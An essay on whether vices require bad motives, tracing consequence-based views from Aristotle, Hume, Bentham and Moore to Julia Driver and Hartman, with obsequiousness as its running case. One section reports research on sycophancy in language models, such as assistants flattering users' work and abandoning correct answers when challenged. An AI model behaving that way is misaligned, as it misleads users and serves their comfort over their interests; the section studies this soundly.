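# Consequence-based accounts of vice that require no bad motive

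## Bad traits, bad motives and bad effects

A vice is a bad trait of character or mind, such as cruelty, cowardice or dogmatism. Philosophers largely agree about which traits are vices but disagree about what makes them so. Many say that a trait is a vice because of what the person who has it wants or fails to care about. Others say that a trait is a vice because it regularly does harm, and that someone can have a vice without wanting anything bad.

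In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes two kinds of people who are too pleasant in company. The obsequious person praises everything, never opposes anyone and thinks he has a duty not to hurt the people he meets. He has no further aim. The flatterer behaves in much the same way, but for money or the things money buys.

It is easy to see why flattery is a vice, since the flatterer is using people. The description of the obsequious person suggests no greed or malice, yet Aristotle calls his state culpable, along with that of the churlish person, who opposes everything and does not care whom he hurts. The good state between these extremes has no name and resembles friendship without the affection. Someone in that state would rather please than hurt, but he will refuse to go along with a person if doing so would bring that person disgrace or injury and opposing him would cause only a little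 pain.

When an obsequious person praises a friend's ruinous business plan, the fault may lie in the effects, since the friend loses his savings and people who live among such praisers regularly come to grief in this way. It may also lie in his priorities, since he puts a pleasant evening above his friend's interests. Aristotle's chapter gives some support to both explanations. He writes that the well-judging companion "will be guided by the consequences", which sounds like a test of results, but being guided by consequences is a state of mind that the obsequious person lacks. The obsequious person also has a false belief about his duty, which fits Aristotle's general picture of vice. *Teorie dei vizi* (Croce 2020) follows the philosopher Heather Battaly in setting out that picture: the vicious person regularly does bad things, has a false conception of the good, believes that he is acting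 well, feels neither inner conflict nor remorse, and deserves blame. So on Aristotle's view there is something wrong inside the obsequious person, even though he has no ill will.

Crerar (2017), in *Motivational approaches to intellectual vice*, distinguishes two versions of the view that a vice requires a defect of motive. On the "presence conception", the vicious person has bad motives. Battaly, whose work often suggests this version, counts among them the desire for easy or comfortable beliefs, or for whatever beliefs will help one fit in with a group. On the "absence conception", lacking good motives is enough. Crerar tests the presence conception on Oblomov, the hero of Ivan Goncharov's novel, who spends much of the book in bed. Oblomov has no wish to stay ignorant and is indifferent to both knowledge and ignorance. If his laziness and incuriosity are vices, as Crerar thinks they plainly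 are, then a vice does not need a bad motive. The absence conception can account for Oblomov, but Crerar rejects it too, arguing that neither version covers the full range of cases.

On the presence conception, an obsequious person has no vice if a wish to please is harmless in itself. On the absence conception, he has a vice if he cares too little about his friend's good. But he may care a great deal and simply have grown up believing that kind people never criticise, in which case his motives are not at fault. An Aristotelian can still object to his false belief, but a critic who wants to set aside his inner life can object only to the effects of his praise.

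### Traits, acts, motives and persons

It is easy to mistake a habit or a single act for a trait of character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) defines a character trait as a well-entrenched disposition to notice, value, feel, choose and act in certain characteristic ways. A habit such as tea-drinking does not go deep enough to count. Because the disposition shows itself in so many ways, the entry calls it reckless to credit someone with a virtue after one good action, or even a series of them, especially without knowing the person's reasons. The same caution presumably applies to vices, so one insincere compliment is not enough to call someone a flatterer.

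A person can also act well without having the corresponding good trait. A trader who deals honestly only for fear of getting caught performs honest acts but is not an honest person. Aristotle held that an act is just in the full sense only if it is the sort of thing a just person does and the agent knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a firm character. John Stuart Mill, by contrast, thought that whoever saves a drowning man does right, whether he acts from duty or in the hope of a reward. Mill's remark concerns the act and leaves open how to judge the rescuer.

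A good motive can have bad effects. *What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?*, a paper in *Oxford Studies in Normative Ethics*, gives the example of a man who gives money to his addicted sister out of compassion and may be keeping her addiction going. It also describes a researcher who finds a cure for cancer because he envies a colleague. Society has every reason to reward the researcher and to encourage others to work as hard, but whether he is virtuous is a separate question. According to the paper, people who judge virtue by results are often asking which dispositions to cultivate, while people who judge it by motives are asking when a particular person deserves credit. This explains much of the disagreement. The paper concedes that it cannot explain all of it, because it would be strange if what makes a disposition a virtue had nothing to do with what makes a person who has it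 virtuous.

Judging one trait is also not enough to judge the whole person. Aristotle held that whoever has one virtue has them all, but many later philosophers find this too strict. If they are right, a flatterer may also be brave and generous. A person can also lack a virtue without having the matching vice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* mentions the conditions in between, such as continence, in which someone acts well but has to struggle against a contrary desire.

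### Judging from inside and from outside

The standard names for the two ways of judging a trait come from the philosopher Julia Driver's *Uneasy Virtue* (2001). Evaluational internalism is the view that factors internal to a person's agency, such as motives and intentions, determine the moral quality of his actions or character. Evaluational externalism is the view that factors outside his agency determine it. In Driver's version, those factors are a trait's actual consequences.

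On the traditional reading, Kant is an internalist because he held that an action's actual effects have no bearing on its moral worth. But a consequentialist can be an internalist too. Someone who calls an action right whenever the agent *expects* good results is judging it by the agent's state of mind. Driver classes Aristotle's view as mixed because it holds that virtue requires both certain psychological states and some connection to actual human flourishing.

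The two camps disagree chiefly about luck. Two towns might be full of obsequious people, alike in everything they think and want. In one, everybody discounts praise and no one is worse off, while in the other, people stake their savings on it. An externalist can call obsequiousness a vice in the second town and a harmless quirk in the first, but a strict internalist has to give the same verdict on both. To the internalist, it seems unfair that a person's character should depend on how his neighbours respond to praise. The externalist replies that the damage is why anyone objected to the trait in the first place. Ordinary opinion gives the strict internalist little support. Hartman and Bronson, in *Consequentialism and Virtue*, cite experiments by Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely in which people without philosophical training gave more weight to whether a trait produces good than to the intentions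 behind it. These experiments are evidence about how people use the word "virtue", but a philosopher may still think they use it badly.

Virtue consequentialism is the best-known form of externalism. In the basic version that Hartman and Bronson state, a trait is a virtue if and only if its consequences are good "in some relevant way", and a vice if and only if they are bad. That phrase leaves much open, and Hartman and Bronson list twelve questions that a full theory has to answer, including whether actual or expected consequences count, and whether a trait must do more good than harm or do better than other traits would. For Driver, a virtue is a character trait that systematically produces more good than not, where "systematically" rules out lucky accidents. The baseline for comparison matters because an obsequious friend may leave someone better off than having no friend would, but much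 worse off than a candid friend would.

Virtue consequentialism is easily confused with consequentialism about right action, which is a thesis about acts. In its simplest form, this thesis holds that an action is obligatory if and only if it produces more good than any alternative open to the agent. A virtue consequentialist may accept or reject it. Someone who accepts both views still has to assess traits and acts separately, because the effects of a trait over many occasions can differ from the effects of a single act. For example, a habitual flatterer who calms an armed man with a compliment does the right thing on that occasion, even though he acts out of a vice.

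Virtue ethics is a related but rival view. Virtue ethicists treat virtue and vice as basic and explain other moral notions through them, whereas virtue consequentialists explain virtue and vice by the good or harm they do. Virtue ethicists still take consequences into account, because they regard practical wisdom as part of full virtue, and practical wisdom includes knowing what one's actions are likely to do to other people. Philosophers use the broader term "virtue theory" for any account of the virtues, so it covers both views.

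### Vices of the mind, and the matter of blame

Aristotle separated excellences of character from excellences of thought, and the modern distinction between moral and epistemic vice descends from his. An epistemic vice is a vice of thinking or inquiry, such as closed-mindedness. Croce contrasts a serial swindler, whose dishonesty explains his broken promises, with voters who believed a fabricated story about a presidential candidate because they were gullible and dogmatic. The dispute about motives and effects applies to both kinds of vice. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020), some philosophers identify moral virtues as traits that promote a good life and intellectual virtues as traits that lead reliably to true belief, while others value both kinds of virtue for their own sake.

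The philosopher Quassim Cassam has carried the outward-looking approach furthest for epistemic vices. He defines them as reprehensible features of someone's character, attitudes or thinking that systematically stop people from gaining, keeping or sharing knowledge. The word "sharing" matters for obsequiousness, because a man who praises a bad poem may know that it is bad and still leave the poet with a false belief about it. The same trait can therefore do moral harm, when the poet gives up his job to write, and epistemic harm, when the poet only goes on overrating his verse.

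The word "reprehensible" matters too, because a trait can be bad even if the person who has it is not to blame for it. The clearest example in Tanesini's *Blaming the intellectually vicious* is a person whom others have indoctrinated into dogmatism and who can no longer change. On Cassam's view, as Tanesini reports it, blame requires responsibility, and responsibility requires some control over either acquiring the trait or revising it. The indoctrinated person has neither kind of control, but Cassam still thinks the dogmatism reflects badly on the person and leaves them open to criticism. Short-sightedness also gets in the way of knowledge, regularly and sometimes severely, but Cassam counts it as a defect rather than a vice because nobody thinks less of a person for it.

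Aristotle would not have recognised a vice like the indoctrinated man's, which deserves criticism but not blame. On Croce's reading, he reserved vice for people who are to blame for their conduct or for their false conception of the good, and excluded those who act from serious illness or from ignorance they could not have overcome. A theorist who judges traits purely by their effects has no such reason to make blame part of the definition, but then needs another way to distinguish vices from other traits with bad effects, such as poor eyesight.

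### An obsequious machine

These distinctions now also apply to sycophancy in language models, which is a tendency to agree with, praise or affirm users more than the facts or their interests warrant. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and are now several generations old. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to have written it or to like it. They often backed down from a correct answer when asked "Are you sure?", and one, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The training method offers part of an explanation. Developers collect human judgments about which of two responses is better, train a second model (a preference model) to predict those judgments, and then adjust the assistant so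 that its responses score highly with the preference model. If raters tend to favour agreement, this process makes the assistant more agreeable, although nobody intended that. To test whether raters do favour it, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses for 23 features, and estimated how much each feature raised the chance that a person would prefer a response. Matching the user's views was among the most predictive features, but the effect was modest. No single feature changed that chance by more than about 6%, and raters also favoured truthful responses. When the researchers selected more strongly for high scores from the preference model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Human ratings are therefore a plausible contributing cause of sycophancy, but probably not the only one.

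A sycophantic language model is closer to the obsequious person than to the flatterer, because it makes no money from a pleased user, though the company that sells it may. Whether it has a vice depends partly on whether sycophancy regularly leaves people worse off or worse informed, and on whether the comparison is with a candid adviser or with no adviser at all. It also depends on what has the trait. Driver reserves virtue for creatures that have minds and characters, and it is an open question whether a language model has either, or whether the trait belongs to some larger system that includes the company and its users. A badly calibrated thermometer misleads everyone who reads it, but nobody thinks it deserves reproach. If a vice has to reflect badly on whatever has it, it is also unclear whether there is anything in a sycophantic model for it to reflect badly on.

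## Hume, Bentham and Moore on judging character by its tendency

Philosophers judged character traits by their general effects long before Driver named the view. David Hume and Jeremy Bentham did so in the eighteenth century, and G. E. Moore did so in 1903. They understood these effects differently, and only Moore left the person's state of mind out of the definition altogether.

### Hume's four kinds of merit

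Hume argues in the conclusion of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) that personal merit consists entirely in mental qualities that are useful or agreeable, either to the person who has them or to others. He illustrates these four classes with a conversation about a new son-in-law called Cleanthes. One speaker praises his honour and humanity, which are useful to others because everyone who deals with him can expect fair and kind treatment. Another mentions his hard work at the law and his quick grasp of business, which will be useful to Cleanthes himself. A third has met him at a party and found his wit and manners agreeable, and a fourth says his cheerfulness keeps his own mind serene even in misfortune. Hume thinks that outside the philosophical schools nobody praises a character on any other ground.

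Hume set out the psychology behind this in his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*. In the section *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, he compares people to strings wound to the same tension, so that the motion of one passes to the rest. Someone who thinks about a generous man imagines the pleasure of the people he helps and comes to share it, and moral approval grows out of this shared pleasure. People sympathise more with their friends than with strangers, so they would constantly contradict one another if each judged only from his own position. They therefore learn to adopt a common point of view and to judge a character by how it affects the person himself and those who deal with him.

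Hume also judges vices by their effects. He writes that drinking strong drink without limit would be no vice if it did no more damage to the body and mind than air or water. He also condemns what he calls the "monkish virtues", among them celibacy, fasting, penance, self-denial, humility and solitude. Hume counts these as vices because they don't make a man richer, more useful, better company or happier, and they dull his understanding and harden his heart.

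*What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* points out that Hume does not criticise the monk's motive, which may well be a good one. The paper finds in the passage a better argument for judging traits by their results than the one Driver later gave. If someone asks why parents should teach their children to be helpful, the natural answer is that help relieves distress. It would be odd to answer that helpful people have good motives. Virtues are dispositions worth teaching, so they must have good effects.

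But the monk's admirers approve of fasting, and if virtue is whatever pleases a spectator, their approval ought to count. Hume answers that superstition has distorted their judgment. Davie (1999), in *Hume on Monkish Virtues*, questions whether Hume's attack on monkish virtues is fully consistent with the rest of his philosophy. The attack also depends on a factual claim about what solitude and self-denial do to people, which Hume presents as common observation without further evidence.

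Some of the faults Hume recognises involve no bad motive. In the *Treatise*, he counts a blundering understanding, constant misjudgment and irresolution as imperfections of character, and remarks that many people would sooner admit to the greatest crimes than be suspected of these faults. Poor judgment ruins a man's affairs even if he wants nothing bad and cares about the truth.

Obsequiousness is hard to place in the fourfold scheme, because praise pleases the person who hears it but may also harm him. Hume gives no formula for weighing the agreeable against the useful, but he says that both immediate liking and reflection on a trait's tendency enter into moral judgment, and that reflection has by far the greater influence. By that standard, the pleasure of an obsequious person's company would count for little against a friend's lost savings.

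### Virtue in rags

Hume raises an objection to his own view that approval comes from sympathy with the people who benefit from a trait. On that view, a trait that benefits nobody should earn no approval, but he thinks a generous man locked in a dungeon is plainly still generous. "Virtue in rags is still virtue," he writes. He replies that people admire a well-designed house even when they know nobody will ever live in it, and fertile soil even in an uninhabited country, because they imagine a cause's usual effect even when some condition for that effect is missing. People do feel more warmly towards a good man whose luck allows him to do good, but on reflection they do not call him more virtuous, because they separate his fortune from his disposition.

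Hume makes the same point with a peach tree in *Why Utility pleases*, another section of the *Enquiry*. A tree that bears good fruit deserves the same praise even if snails destroy the peaches before they ripen. He says we judge actions and characters morally by their tendencies and ignore their "real accidental consequences".

In *Justice and the Tendency towards Good*, Chamberlain extends this reading to single acts. On his interpretation, Hume thinks people approve of a virtuous act if it belongs to a type that tends to the public good, even if the act itself neither makes anyone happy nor aims to. Hume's discussion of justice fits this well. A judge who enforces the law may take money from a poor man and give it to a rich one. That decision may do no good by itself, but the whole system of law benefits everyone.

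Hume thinks good effects are not enough for virtue, because the thing that produces them must also have a mind. Although he compares characters with houses and trees, he says in a note to *Why Utility pleases* that a useful house and a virtuous person inspire different kinds of feeling. A good magistrate inspires affection and esteem, and he thinks nature has made "thinking rational beings" the only proper objects of such feelings. People speak of the virtues of herbs and minerals, but he dismisses this as a caprice of language.

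### How far Hume is a forerunner

Other passages in the *Treatise* seem to support the opposite view. In *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, Hume states that "all virtuous actions derive their merit only from virtuous motives". The outward performance has no merit and serves only as a sign of inner motives. People blame a father for neglecting his child because the neglect shows a lack of natural affection. If they learn that someone had the right motive but that unknown circumstances kept him from acting on it, they withdraw their blame.

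The two parts of Hume's theory are compatible if one applies to actions and the other to motives. *Hume on the Artificial Virtues* (2014) explains that moral approval, for Hume, is directed fundamentally at motives and lasting traits of mind and character, a view as old as Plato and Aristotle. An action therefore gets its merit from its motive, and the motive gets its merit from being useful or agreeable. The father's neglect is bad because it reveals a lack of affection, and a lack of affection in parents is bad largely because children suffer from it.

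Driver says that her theory is no more radical than Hume's. *What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* disagrees, citing his sentence about virtuous motives as evidence that he was not ultimately a consequentialist about virtue. That sentence cannot settle the matter, because it is about the merit of actions, not about what makes a motive virtuous. Another remark in the same section of the *Treatise* is harder to fit into a theory of effects, because it compares one mind with other minds and doesn't mention results. Hume observes that people judge a passion by its usual strength in human nature. A man normally loves his children more than his nephews and his nephews more than his cousins, and people disapprove of anyone who departs far from this pattern in either direction.

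It is also uncertain how lasting the traits Hume has in mind are. He says that moral judgment concerns "durable principles of the mind", which sounds like settled character. *Hume on Characters, Virtues, and 'Durable Principles of the Mind'* instead interprets such a principle as a fairly short-lived run of perceptions that lets an observer connect an action with the agent's mind. Hume therefore anticipates virtue consequentialism chiefly in how he explains why good traits are good. He still looks for those traits in a person's motives, and he judges them by the effects they tend to have, whether or not those effects occur.

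### Bentham on motives

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (printed in 1780 and published in 1789), Bentham goes further than Hume in separating a motive's value from its kind. He holds that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. A motive is the prospect of getting some pleasure or avoiding some pain, so he argues that no kind of motive is bad in itself. In a footnote, he applies this even to malice. He holds that the pleasure a man takes in the thought of his enemy's pain is good while it lasts and before any bad consequences arrive. In his later *Table of the Springs of Action* (1817), he adds that no kind of motive is exclusively good either.

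Bentham argues that words like "avarice" and "lust", which most people would say name obviously bad motives, already imply a judgment. People call a man's motive "lucre" if he kills for money and "industry" if he ploughs a field for money, although he wants the same thing in both cases. To avoid prejudging motives, Bentham looks for a neutral name for each one and then describes good and bad acts that can come from it.

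One of Bentham's cases concerns the wish to be liked, which he calls "the desire of ingratiating one's self". A man who wants to win a woman's affection, and to keep it after they marry, does everything he can to make her happy, so far as his other duties allow. People find his motive praiseworthy. If he poisons a woman she is on bad terms with, for the same purpose, they find it abominable. In a third version, he wants the favour of someone richer or more powerful and makes himself subservient to that person's pleasures, which may be lawful. People call this servility. Bentham insists that the motive is the same in all three versions, and that the names people give it reflect their opinion of the conduct.

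Bentham ranks motives by how often they lead people to do what benefits everyone, with goodwill at the top, followed by love of reputation and then the desire for friendship. He thinks the wish to be liked does more good when a person needs to be liked by more people. So he supposes that an English member of parliament, who has many people to please, is probably a better character than a vizier's secretary in Constantinople. On this account, a courtier and a popular politician might be equally eager to please and differ only in how much good this leads them to do.

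### Bentham on dispositions

Bentham says that if no kind of motive is bad in itself, what can be bad about a person is his disposition, a convenient fiction that stands for whatever is permanent in his frame of mind. He holds that a disposition, like everything else, is good or bad according to its effects on the happiness of the community. He calls a man's disposition mischievous if, whatever the man's motives, one would expect him to do or intend acts with an apparently harmful tendency more readily than acts with an apparently beneficial one.

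Bentham therefore sees no sign of a bad disposition in someone who prosecutes a baker for selling short weight purely because the two have quarrelled. The motive is ill will, but acts of this kind would do no harm however often the person repeated them. Nor does goodwill guarantee a good disposition. A father hardly shows a mischievous disposition by stealing a loaf for his starving children, but he certainly does by setting fire to a house full of people so that he can steal money to buy bread for one hungry child.

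Bentham's theory is less externalist than it first looks, because by "apparently" he means apparent to the agent. If a man expects his act to do harm and by luck it does good, we have just as much reason to think badly of his disposition as if it had done harm. The outcome alone, apart from what he expected, is no evidence about his disposition either way. Later in the chapter, Bentham describes a man's disposition as "the sum of his intentions" over a period, and he measures its goodness by how sensitive the man is to social motives such as benevolence.

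Bentham reconciles this with his talk of effects by making two empirical assumptions. The first is that people usually bring about what they intend. A butcher who means to knock down an ox usually does so, though he may miss and hit a man. The second is that someone who intends harm on one occasion is likely to intend it on another. Intentions are therefore good evidence of future effects. Bentham needs such evidence because his subject is punishment, and a court wants to know how dangerous an offender is. He thinks it worse to kill for sport than for self-preservation, partly because everyone has reason to fear a man who kills for sport.

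The evidence fails when a person regularly does harm while expecting to do good, like the obsequious man who believes that praise helps his friends. If he thinks each compliment is beneficial, he does not meet Bentham's definition of a mischievous disposition, even if his praise harms many friends. Yet Bentham's general principle, that dispositions are good or bad by their effects, implies that the man's disposition is bad. Bentham does not discuss this kind of case, in which his definition and his principle conflict.

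### Moore's definition

Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) removes the difficulty by leaving intentions out. In its fifth chapter, Moore defines a virtue as a habitual disposition to perform actions that generally produce the best possible results. A disposition can meet this definition without a good motive, though a good motive can add value of its own. Moore treats whether a virtue is also good in itself as a separate question, and he thinks that many are not. One of his examples is his own honesty. He habitually refrains from stealing without thinking of duty or of the good that results. He counts this habit as a virtue because it is very useful for people to have, but he sees no value in it apart from its usefulness.

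A matching definition of vice would cover the sincere obsequious man if his kind of praise generally has bad results. Moore's standard for virtue is also demanding, because a habit that does more good than harm can still fall short of the best possible results.

### Which effects, and in what circumstances

Hume, Bentham and Moore appeal to different kinds of effect, and later theorists can choose among them. Bentham judges a person by the effects that person expects. Moore's definition refers to the results that certain actions generally have, whatever anyone expects. Hume's "tendency" is what a character is fitted to do when nothing gets in the way, regardless of what the agent foresees or what actually happens to him.

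It is also unclear whose good counts. Bentham speaks of the happiness of the community. Hume observes that people judge a statesman by what he does for his own country and disregard the harm he does to its enemies. He defends this practice by arguing that mankind as a whole does better when each person has a limited object to care for.

Deciding which circumstances to judge a trait in is harder still. Hume trusts his readers to tell nature from accident, and they can in the case of snails on a peach tree. The town where everybody discounts praise is harder. Its people's scepticism might be an accident, like the snails, that hides what obsequiousness naturally does. But it might instead be a standing condition, like the climate in which a tree has to be judged, and in that case obsequiousness has no bad tendency in that town.

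## Driver's theory of virtue and vice, 2000 to 2003

Driver judges a trait by its actual effects. She opens *Uneasy Virtue* by attacking Aristotle's view that virtue requires knowledge, and develops a consequentialist theory to replace it only in the fourth of the book's five chapters.

On Aristotle's view, as Driver reads it, a person acts generously only if she sees that others are in need and knowingly helps them. In Driver's example, someone who turns on the living-room light also lifts her arm and rearranges some atoms, but she turns on the light intentionally only if she understands her action as turning on the light. Aristotle also requires practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about how to act. Many modern philosophers have kept the idea that a good person sees things as they are. J. L. Mackie, for example, wrote that a vice distorts a person's appreciation of his situation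 and depends on that distortion to persist. Driver thinks this tradition sets the intellectual standard too high, and she looks for virtues that depend on a mistake. One such virtue would be enough to refute Aristotle's condition, because he applies it to every virtue.

### Modesty

Driver's main example is modesty. In *The Virtues of Ignorance* (2001), the book's second chapter, she quotes Sherlock Holmes telling Watson that he cannot count modesty as a virtue. Holmes thinks that a logician should see everything exactly as it is, and that underrating oneself departs from the truth as much as exaggerating one's powers. Driver agrees that modest people underrate themselves, but she still considers modesty a virtue.

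Driver supports her claim that modest people underrate themselves with two observations, which *Are there Virtues of Ignorance?* (2009) presents as her tests for any account of modesty. The first is that the sentence "I am modest" sounds odd. Her account explains this because people who call themselves modest imply that they are better than they let on, so they can't be underrating themselves. The second is that genuine modesty differs from false modesty. This rules out defining modesty by behaviour alone because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modesty and Humility* points out, people who are not modest can act as if they were. On her account, falsely modest people know their own worth and only pretend to underrate it.

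According to *A Dilemma for Driver on Virtues of Ignorance* (2020), Driver holds that a modest person underestimates his worth only to a limited degree, and does so despite the available evidence. Einstein would have been modest if he had thought himself a great physicist but not the greatest of the twentieth century. Someone who has never noticed his talents isn't modest on this account, because he might become conceited as soon as he found out about them. A modest person has to be disposed to disbelieve the truth about himself, although he doesn't realise that he is going against the evidence.

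Driver finds this error valuable partly because it is charming. People say that a beautiful woman is more beautiful for not knowing it. The error also reduces envy and rivalry, since a modest person spends little time ranking herself against others. If modesty is a virtue and Driver describes it correctly, at least one virtue depends on ignorance. By Mackie's definition, modesty would be a vice, because it lasts only as long as the modest person has a distorted view of herself.

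*A Dilemma for Driver on Virtues of Ignorance* replies that the modest person must be ignorant either of something worth knowing or of something trivial. Ignorance of something worth knowing looks like a defect. A woman considering adopting an orphan ought to know how good a parent she would be, and when a clever student calls herself stupid, her friends try to correct her. Ignorance of something trivial is no intellectual failing, so modesty of that kind is compatible with the good judgment that Aristotle requires. Einstein, for example, might have been too absorbed in physics to think about his reputation. But he wouldn't then clearly fit Driver's definition, which excludes people who have merely never considered their merits.

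The argument is stronger when the missing knowledge is valuable, and here the paper also charges Driver with circularity. She uses modesty as an agreed example of a virtue to argue for judging traits by their effects, so if someone doubts that modesty is a virtue, she can't answer by pointing to its good effects.

The example would also fail if Driver were wrong about what modesty is. Michael Winter, for instance, thinks it is a disposition not to talk about one's accomplishments, which a person can have while knowing exactly how good she is. Driver's point about false modesty seems to count against this view, because a vain person can also keep quiet about his accomplishments.

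### Blind charity and Huckleberry Finn

Blind charity, another of Driver's examples, is a disposition to see people's good qualities and miss their defects. Her model is Jane Bennet in *Pride and Prejudice*, who thinks well of everyone. A blindly charitable woman might sincerely praise a bad poem because she noticed only its good lines. Driver also lists some kinds of trust and forgiveness, as well as impulsive courage, in which a man has all the facts but fails to put them together and see that he is in danger.

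Huckleberry Finn makes a different kind of mistake. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck protects Jim, who is escaping from slavery, even though he believes this is wrong. He understands what he is doing and is mistaken only about its morality. If a virtuous person must know that he is acting rightly, Huck shows no virtue in protecting Jim.

*What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* objects, following Slote's *Driver's Virtues* (2004), that such traits look like virtues only because readers assume something good behind them. Huck deserves admiration if he can't bring himself to betray a friend, but not if he protects Jim out of spite towards someone else. The objection exposes a gap in the argument, because Jane and Huck both mean well despite lacking knowledge. Their cases count against Aristotle's knowledge condition but leave open whether a virtue needs a good motive.

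### What the definition says

Driver thinks the value of these traits must come from their good effects, since it doesn't come from the intellectual excellence of the people who have them. By her definition, a character trait is a virtue if it does "more good (in the actual world) than not systematically". Hartman (2015), in *Utilitarian Moral Virtue, Admiration, and Luck*, states the matching definition of vice as a character trait that systematically brings about more bad than not in the actual world. Driver uses "good" to mean the flourishing of beings in the moral community, and she doesn't commit to any particular account of flourishing.

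For Driver, a character trait has to be psychological. She imagines someone who smells so good that tensions ease whenever he walks into a room. His smell regularly does good, but it is not a moral virtue. But a trait can count as a virtue or vice even if nobody chose or cultivated it. Phineas Gage was responsible and likable until an accident damaged the frontal lobes of his brain, after which he became untrustworthy. Driver considers him vicious, even if people might not blame him for becoming so. Likewise, a nasty man who turned gentle after a blow to the head would have virtues. People may admire generosity more in someone who worked to acquire it, but Driver thinks the extra admiration is for his disposition to improve himself. In the book's conclusion, Driver holds that a trait that produces good is a moral virtue "however acquired".

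The word "systematically" allows for exceptions and rules out flukes. Hartman takes it to mean that the trait causes its effects regularly. Dolin (2025), in *Against obstructivism*, takes it to mean that the trait has those effects on a large scale, so kindness is still a virtue even if the kindness of an unlucky few does mostly harm. A rare trait that does harm every time could therefore be a vice on one reading but not on the other.

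Driver uses this tolerance of exceptions against Hume in *A Consequentialist Theory of Virtue* (2001), the book's fourth chapter. Hume noticed that people gently reproach a man for being "too good" when he carries his concern for others too far, and inferred that benevolence must have some merit apart from its usefulness. Driver suggests that benevolence may just be a useful trait that occasionally fails. Elsewhere in the book she compares a virtue that fails in unusual circumstances to a fishing rod, which is still resilient even though it would snap under a steamroller.

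Driver also counts a trait's effects across everyone who has it, not only its effects in one person. An obsequious man therefore has a vice if obsequiousness generally does harm where he lives, even if his friends have always ignored his compliments.

### Kindness as a vice

Driver counts only a trait's effects in the actual world. On her theory, whether a trait is a virtue or a vice in a possible world, meaning a complete way things might have been, depends only on what it does in that world. Kindness is a virtue in this world because it does mostly good here. As Dolin explains, in a world where kindness did mostly harm on a large scale and cruelty did mostly good, kindness would be a vice and cruelty a virtue. Kind people in that world could have the same feelings and intentions as kind people in this one.

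Whether a trait is a virtue or a vice can also vary within a single world. Jane Bennet's blind charity is a virtue in rural England, where it makes her pleasant company, but it would be a vice in Nazi Germany, where it would keep her from noticing injustice. Driver calls a virtue "fragile" when a change of context can easily stop it from being a virtue. Similarly, obsequiousness could be a vice in the town where people trust praise and harmless in the town where they discount it. Hartman observes that the boundaries between contexts are vague, so it may be unclear whether two neighbouring towns count as separate contexts.

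Particular virtues can still have characteristic motives on Driver's theory. She says that a generous person, for example, typically wants to benefit others and intends to help them. She even thinks that all actual human virtues tend to produce good intentions, because people usually bring about the good they aim at. But she regards this as a fact about human beings that could have been otherwise.

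To show how, she describes an imaginary species called Mutors. A Mutor child lives twice as long if someone beats it at exactly 5.57 years of age, and a few Mutors have an intense desire to beat children of exactly that age. Parents bring their children to these beaters so that the children will live longer. The beaters don't care about that and beat the children because they enjoy it. Their trait systematically does more good than harm, so by Driver's definition it is a virtue. The case supplies a plainly bad motive, which the examples of Jane and Huck lacked.

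Driver admits that the result seems wrong to her too. She thinks human experience has distorted the intuition, because among human beings good intentions and good results nearly always go together, and people who enjoy beating children do terrible harm. She also compares the beaters to a doctor who vaccinates children skilfully but cares only about his income. Parents will still seek him out. Hartman answers that parents may value the doctor's skill without thinking it a moral virtue, just as people may value the man who smells good. That seems a fair reply, since Driver herself accepts that a trait can be socially useful without being a moral virtue. Her suggestion about distorted intuitions is harder to assess because, as Hartman says, such explanations are hard to refute and equally hard to confirm.

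The Mutors are an imaginary species whose virtue has a bad motive. Under Driver's matching definition of vice, a trait with an innocent motive can be a vice, and there are human examples. If his kind of praise does mostly harm, the sincere obsequious man has such a vice, much as he would on Moore's approach.

### Hartman's version

Hartman accepts the utilitarian outline of this theory but tries to reduce the role of luck in it. Bradley had already objected that a run of flukes could stop malice from counting as a vice. Hartman adds an argument in which Jane Bennet, imagined as modest, trusting and forgiving as well as blindly charitable, travels to Nazi Germany. There she would think too little of her own opinion to challenge the authorities, believe that the government was working for the common good, and forgive its crimes. All four of her traits would become vices even if she never acted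 on them, because whether they are virtues or vices depends on what such traits generally do in that place. If she then visited several more countries, her moral character might change from day to day. Hartman finds it implausible that a person could become good or bad just by travelling.

His remedy is to count a trait's effects in both the actual world and nearby possible worlds, which differ only slightly from it. Malice that does good through a series of accidents is then not a virtue, because it does harm in most nearby worlds. Jane's traits keep the same status wherever she goes, and obsequiousness is judged the same way in both towns. The change brings the theory closer to Hume's, since Hume ignored the snails when he judged the peach tree.

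Driver had considered and rejected the idea of judging a trait by its effects in nearby possible worlds. Her example is a high-spirited girl called Sally, whose mother was once nearly run over by a truck but lived to bring her up well. In nearby worlds, the mother dies and Sally's high spirits become disruptive. Driver thinks it makes no sense to call Sally's actual high spirits a vice because of what happens in those worlds. She argues that moral evaluation has a practical purpose, which is to identify who can be relied on to do good in the actual world.

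Hartman replies that Sally's upbringing changed the trait itself, so her disciplined high spirits and the undisciplined kind are different dispositions. On reliability, he compares two racehorses that have each won five races. Lightning is faster than the others, while Thunder is slow and won only because the leading horses fell every time. Anyone betting on the next race should choose Lightning. Hartman's version works better if the purpose of calling a trait a virtue is to predict what it will do, though Driver's still suits someone who wants to know how much harm a trait has actually done.

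Hartman's change removes less of the original theory than it may seem to. A trait with a bad motive can still be a virtue if it reliably does good. The beaters presumably still qualify, since the biology of Mutor children makes the benefit reliable. Hartman's version also doesn't require a bad motive for vice.

In both versions, virtue comes in degrees, and a better virtue systematically produces more good. Hartman, following Bradley, points out that "more good" is ambiguous. If it means more total good, wit might be a better virtue than generosity just because people joke more often than they give. He prefers to measure the average good produced each time someone exercises the trait. Applied to vices, this measure could make obsequiousness a lesser vice than cruelty even if it did more damage altogether, because a single compliment usually does little harm.

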